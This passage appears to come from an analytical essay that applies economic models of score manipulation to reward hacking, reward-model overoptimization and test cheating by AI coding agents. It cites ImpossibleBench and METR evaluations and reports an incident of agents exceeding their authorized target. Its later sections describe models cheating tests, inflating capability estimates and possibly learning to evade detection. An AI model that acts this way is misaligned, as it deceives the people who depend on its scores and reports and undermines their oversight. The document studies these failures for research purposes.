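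These failures are plausible, but the argument for them is theoretical. Lv and colleagues' first proposition is that a classifier trained for rational agents keeps making errors on biased ones. To show this, they assume that some people near the boundary end up on the wrong side, which is close to assuming the result. As one example of irrationality, they observe that loan applicants who see themselves as just below a threshold tend to make small adjustments, while those far below give up. Rational applicants in the ordinary model would do the same, because the threshold is harder to reach from farther away.

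The Kenyan data give only partial support for loss aversion. Participants responded less to deductions than to rewards, whereas loss-averse people might be expected to respond more. But the two tasks were not equally hard, since someone who makes three calls a week can add 10 but can't drop 10. If effort itself feels like a loss, as Lv and colleagues assume, people would manipulate less under any payment. An evaluator who estimates costs from behaviour, as Björkegren and colleagues did, would then estimate a higher c, which accounts for this reluctance without the evaluator having to know its cause.

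### When AI writes the application

Generative AI has made one kind of manipulation much easier. Employers used to learn something from a carefully tailored cover letter, because writing one took time and the applicants who made the effort tended to be better workers. A language model can now tailor a letter in seconds.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, study applications on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs. They used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job posting. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers with well-tailored applications before language models became widely available, but not afterwards. This part of the study measures employers' behavior and indicates that tailoring lost much of its value to them as a proxy.

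To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market and simulated what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, than in the market before language models.

This need not contradict Hennessy and Goodhart, because the effect of easier manipulation depends on how it changes the differences between applicants. Their evaluator loses no information when applicants share the same manipulation costs, and AI would bring those costs closer together if it made good letters almost effortless for everybody. Suppose half of all applicants cannot pad a feature and the other half add 2 units. The table shows three ways AI could change this. For the score rule, the slope stays at 1, the intercept is right on average, and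 an evaluator who ignored the feature would have an error of 1. For the cutoff rule, true features are spread evenly from 0 to 10, applicants at 6 or above are qualified, and the evaluator posts the best cutoff.

| Effect of AI | Units each half can add | Squared error under the score rule | Wrong decisions under the cutoff rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 and 2 | 1 | 10% |
| Gives everyone the same ability | 2 and 2 | 0 | 0% |
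| Helps everyone equally | 2 and 4 | 1 | 10% |
| Helps only those who could already pad | 0 and 4 | 4 | 20% |

Under either rule, AI makes applications more informative if it evens out applicants' ability to pad them, and less informative if it widens the differences. It may widen the differences at first, when only some applicants use it, and then narrow them once nearly everyone has it.

But the table assumes that padding adds to a natural difference between applicants, which remains underneath. Cover letters seem to work differently. Part of their value came from the effort of writing them, since good applicants found it easier or more worthwhile to write a tailored letter. Unlike in the case where differences in effort are unrelated to the outcome, employers could use these differences to identify good applicants. A tool that removes the differences also removes that part of the letter's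 value.

An AI tool can also bring all letters to the same standard instead of improving each by the same amount. If two applicants would have written letters worth 4 and 7, the employer can still tell them apart when AI adds 2 points to each, but not when it raises both to 9. The second case resembles separable costs under a score rule, and no change to the intercept or slope can recover the difference between the applicants.

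Galdin and Silbert's evidence fits this second case better than a uniform shift, because employers could have allowed for a uniform shift and continued to reward the best letters. The evidence doesn't show whether AI has also made other proxies, such as test scores or portfolios of work, equally easy for everyone to pad. An employer could ask a sample of applicants to write a letter under supervision and compare it with the one they submitted. If the submitted letters are all better by a similar amount, the employer can raise its standard and keep using them. If they are equally good regardless of how well the applicants write on their own, it needs a different proxy.

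## AI systems trained or selected to raise a score

The freelancers who used a language model to tailor their letters were the agents, but when a developer trains a language model to raise a score, the AI system is the agent. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether or not anything in the system resembles a decision to manipulate. The system doesn't read the rule and weigh costs as a loan applicant does.

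Many developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer by how likely people are to prefer it. The developer then adjusts the language model to make its answers score higher. Every increase in the score counts, so this is a score rule. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a higher reward without the improvement the reward was meant to measure.

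Developers usually limit reward hacking with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the original model's. The divergence is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. If the original model gave a certain answer half the time and the new one always gives it, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Training maximizes the average score minus λ times the KL divergence, where λ is the weight of the penalty.

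### The KL penalty as a quadratic cost

Under one assumption, this penalty equals the quadratic cost in Hennessy and Goodhart's model. The following derivation is an illustration, not a result from their paper.

Suppose the scores of the original model's answers follow a bell curve with variance s². The way to raise the average score by a with the least KL divergence is to shift the whole curve by a, which gives a divergence of a²/(2s²). The penalty is therefore λa²/(2s²). This equals ca²/2 with c = λ/s², and each extra unit of score is worth 1, so training stops at

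a = 1/c = s²/λ

Suppose the score is the sum of true value and an independent error, each following a bell curve with a variance of 1. The score's variance, s², is then 2. With λ = 0.5, the average score rises by 4. True value and error contribute equally to the variance, so the average of each rises by 2.

| λ | KL divergence | Rise in score | Rise in true value | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
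| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

A developer who took the score at face value would be increasingly wrong as λ fell, but weakening the penalty would never make the answers worse. Unlike Hennessy and Goodhart's evaluator, the developer doesn't have to guess c, because it sets λ itself and can measure s² by scoring a sample of answers.

The match isn't complete, because Hennessy and Goodhart's agents only manipulate, while half of the rise here is real. Training also doesn't change the relationship between score and value. Answers with a score of u have an average true value of u/2 both before and after training, because the penalty and the reward treat all answers with the same score alike. A developer who had fitted that equation before training would correctly predict a true gain of 2 from a score gain of 4.

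### True reward that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more judgements of answers than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized language models against the proxies and checked the results against the gold reward.

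They optimized either by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model towards higher-scoring answers, or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy score continued to rise. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

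- for best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the change in gold reward, and α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues guessed its form from data on up to 1,000 answers, and that form correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. In the Gaussian illustration, true value rises by exactly d, which is the same formula with α = 1 and β = 0, so the disagreement is entirely about β.

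Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell more slowly. More training data helped too, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The KL penalty was less useful than the illustration suggests, because it made training settle earlier without raising the gold reward at any given distance from the original model. Stopping early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

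### Which assumption fails

Gao and colleagues prove that if the score is true value plus independent error, and both are normally distributed, true value must rise with the score. Since true value fell as the score rose, at least one of these conditions was false.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with a heavier tail than a bell curve's, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than at any exponential rate. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², so that one answer in a million has an error above 1,000. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average error by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If it instead gives answers with errors above 10,000 one time in a thousand, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.01. With a bell curve of variance 1, raising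 the average by 10 would require a divergence of 50.

Under heavy tails, the quadratic penalty disappears. The model can get a very high score from a few extreme answers while the rest barely change, so its average true value does not change. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that it is possible under any KL penalty if the error is heavy-tailed, but that true value can grow without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. Training may not find the extreme answers, and an upper limit on the reward rules them out.

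They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores of ordinary text from a language model looked close to a bell curve, though one test on random strings of text was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best find 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of about 13. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. But heavy tails are an unlikely explanation for the fall that Gao and colleagues saw, especially since heavy-tailed independent errors can return true value to its starting level but not push it below.

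The other candidate is independence, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. Suppose the score depends only on an answer's length, x, measured in standard deviations from the average. Longer answers are better up to a point, so true value is x − x²/4, but the reward model was trained on few very long answers and gives every answer a score of x. Lengths are normally distributed, so training with a KL penalty of weight λ raises the average length by 1/λ.

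| λ | Rise in score | Change in true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | −1.25 |

True value now rises and then falls, even though nothing has a heavy tail. Its change is d(1.41 − 0.5d), the same form as the best-of-n curve. The fall occurs entirely because the error, x²/4, is largest for the answers that training favours most. This example can't prove what happened in the experiments, but Gao and colleagues favour a similar explanation. They expect that the fall came mostly from extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship fails at unusual values, and they also use answer length as their example.

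El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, and finds that the tail alone then doesn't determine the outcome. In one of its examples, large discrepancies occur mainly when the goal is low, and optimizing the measure drives the goal to zero. The goal falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, the reverse of what tail weight alone would suggest. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, distinguish three causal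 structures that can link a goal to its measure, including a hidden common cause, and argue that a learner unaware of the structure ends up misaligned with the goal.

Hennessy and Goodhart's model cannot represent this failure, because its outcome is the same weighted sum of features however extreme the features become. Lowering the intercept would not help in the length example, because a developer would have to know the length at which longer answers stop being better.

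### Newer experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall as in the 2022 models when methods train directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. The curve for reinforcement learning also fit these methods.

Developers now also train on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks each answer against. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a run on medical questions in which a separate measure of quality peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps. The rubric score kept rising, to 72%, while quality fell to about 28%. On science questions, quality fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

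The largest recent study concerns the height of the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also proved a limit on the gain in true reward for a simplified setting in which true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

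gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, the developer gains by optimizing harder. Once K exceeds the other term, only more data can raise the limit, and it does so very slowly. If the gain is proportional to √log M, 500 times as much data raises the gain by about 40%.

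In their experiments, a curve in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward when the labels were accurate, and about 95% when they were noisy. A curve in log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The theorem explains why there is a ceiling but not why reward falls afterwards. Aouad and colleagues show that the limit is attainable in a setting where the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data and optimizing it harder never does harm.

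### Passing tests without doing the task

Developers also reward coding systems for passing a set of tests. This is a cutoff rule, because a program gets full reward if it passes and none if it nearly passes. The reward has an upper limit, so catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur, but a program that passes by exploiting a flaw in the tests gets the same reward as a correct one.

Under the KL-penalized objective, training multiplies the probability of every passing answer to a task by the same factor. If training continues until every answer passes, correct answers and exploits therefore remain in their original ratio.

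| Task | Correct, before | Exploits, before | Correct, after | Exploits, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 20% | 2% | 91% | 9% |
| Hard | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 91% |

Exploits become dominant where correct answers are rare, much as applicants pad their applications only if they don't already qualify. This calculation treats exploits and correct answers alike if they earn the same reward, but real training may not. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training updates favour the exploits.

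The Jury's remedy of raising the cutoff works only if a score is harder to pad by a large amount than by a small one. A program that recognizes the tests, or interferes with them, may pass 100 tests as easily as 10, so a stricter cutoff would mainly reject honest programs. Manipulation can also show up as bunching in scores on a finer scale, but a record of passes and failures hides it.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often AI systems cheat to pass tests. They took programming tasks from two benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require incompatible results. They told each system to follow the instructions rather than the tests, so a system could pass only by cheating.

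GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks based on SWE-bench, which consists of real bugs in large software projects. It passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which has short self-contained problems. More capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models that Zhong and colleagues tested cheated less than an older one.

Companies now report similar tests. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes one. The table compares these rates with GPT-5's under looser and stricter instructions.

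| Test | System | Looser or no instructions against cheating | Stricter instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Anthropic, impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Anthropic, impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Anthropic, impossible computer tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
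| Anthropic, impossible computer tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The companies and researchers used different tasks, so only rows for the same test are comparable. All the rates come from tasks with no honest solution, so they don't measure what share of ordinary passes are fake.

The cutoff model has trouble explaining the effect of instructions, because a few extra sentences change neither the value of passing nor the cost of manipulating. Some of the 92% may be obedience, since the loosest instructions told the system to pass all the tests. But GPT-5 still cheated more than 85% of the time under the next stricter set, which left that demand out. Anyone who estimated a manipulation cost from one set of instructions would badly mispredict behaviour under another.

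Other results fit the model better. When Zhong and colleagues let systems stop and refer a flawed task to a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, as we would expect if the penalty for failing had shrunk. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped systems from altering the tests, but systems could still write code to suit them.

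### One system with three time horizons

Cheating can also make it impossible to determine how capable a system is. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol published in June 2026, METR detected more cheating than for any other public model it had run on the same software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed.

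| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Counting a cheat as a failure underrates a system that could have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success overrates one that couldn't. Discarding the cheats left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. This suggests that cheating was common on hard tasks, as in the calculation above, but the remaining sample no longer represents those tasks.

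Hennessy and Goodhart's correction would require knowing how much cheating had inflated each result. METR could often tell that the system had cheated, but not what it would have done otherwise. Instead, METR used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that the system was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR states that it did not change any conclusions as a result.

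### What neither model contains

In both models, the evaluator knows every way to manipulate and is uncertain only about the amounts. Even a cautious evaluator who guards against several possible cost functions must list them first. A developer training an AI system often first learns of an exploit when the system uses it, and so can't assign the exploit a cost in advance.

Both models also treat costs as fixed, whereas a more capable system may find exploits more easily. In the Gaussian illustration, c = λ/s² falls when the scores of the original model's answers vary more. Suppose a stronger model raises the variance of the error from 1 to 4 while the penalty λ stays at 0.5. The score then rises by 10 instead of 4, but true value still rises by 2, so the gap grows from 2 to 8.

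The evidence that this happens is mixed. In the 2022 experiments, language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively and warned against extrapolating to stronger ones. The *ImpossibleBench* results suggest that more capable models cheat more, but the improvement among Claude models shows that training can counteract this.

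The most fundamental difference is that training changes the agent. When a lender withdraws a rule, applicants stop padding because it no longer helps them. A trained system keeps behaving the same way even when nobody is scoring it. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), who measured how often frontier models exploit flawed tasks in eight environments, cites evidence that training on exploitable rewards can increase deception and the sabotage of code and oversight once the system is in use. This harm falls outside the measure, so neither a slope nor a threshold captures it.

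### Retraining and better graders

A developer can argue that none of this is permanent, because it can either collect new judgements on the trained model's answers, fit a new reward model and train again, or buy a better grader.

Retraining resembles refitting a rule every year. Gao and colleagues calculated its expected effect, assuming α and β stay the same in every round. Covering a distance d in k equal rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward, so the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The gain comes entirely from reducing the later decline, and the part of the gap due to independent noise remains.

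*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge and much smaller models as proxies. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank from round to round, but most improvements tailed off after the third, and a small gap remained after the fourth with every method tested. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked far better than using only the latest. These results roughly agree with the calculation, although four rounds are too few to show whether the remaining gap would eventually close.

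Wolf and colleagues got reliable results when they returned to the original model at the start of every round. When they continued from an already trained model, it often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with a better reward model. A new rule is enough to change the behaviour of Hennessy and Goodhart's agents, but Wolf and colleagues also had to replace the trained model with the original.

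*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether better graders help by training models against one grader and evaluating them with three leading models from different families. Stronger graders greatly reduced the number of criteria that a trained model only appeared to meet, but didn't eliminate the problem. They did nothing about qualities that the rubric left out, so even an accurate score could be a poor measure of overall quality. Graders using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

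One claim of a restored measure concerns GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company built an evaluation to test whether a system facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in the released product, did so in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

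According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, does not find it encouraging when specific kinds of misbehaviour fall from a high rate to almost zero. In June, METR had raised the related concern that a system with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection. A test for cheating is also a proxy, and training can improve the test result without improving the behaviour.

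Whether it did so here depends on how closely the training resembled the test. A few days after release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was updated to clarify that relationship and which evaluations the company had built after training. The card also acknowledged that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Evaluations built after training are better evidence, but only until the developer starts using their results to choose or train its next model.
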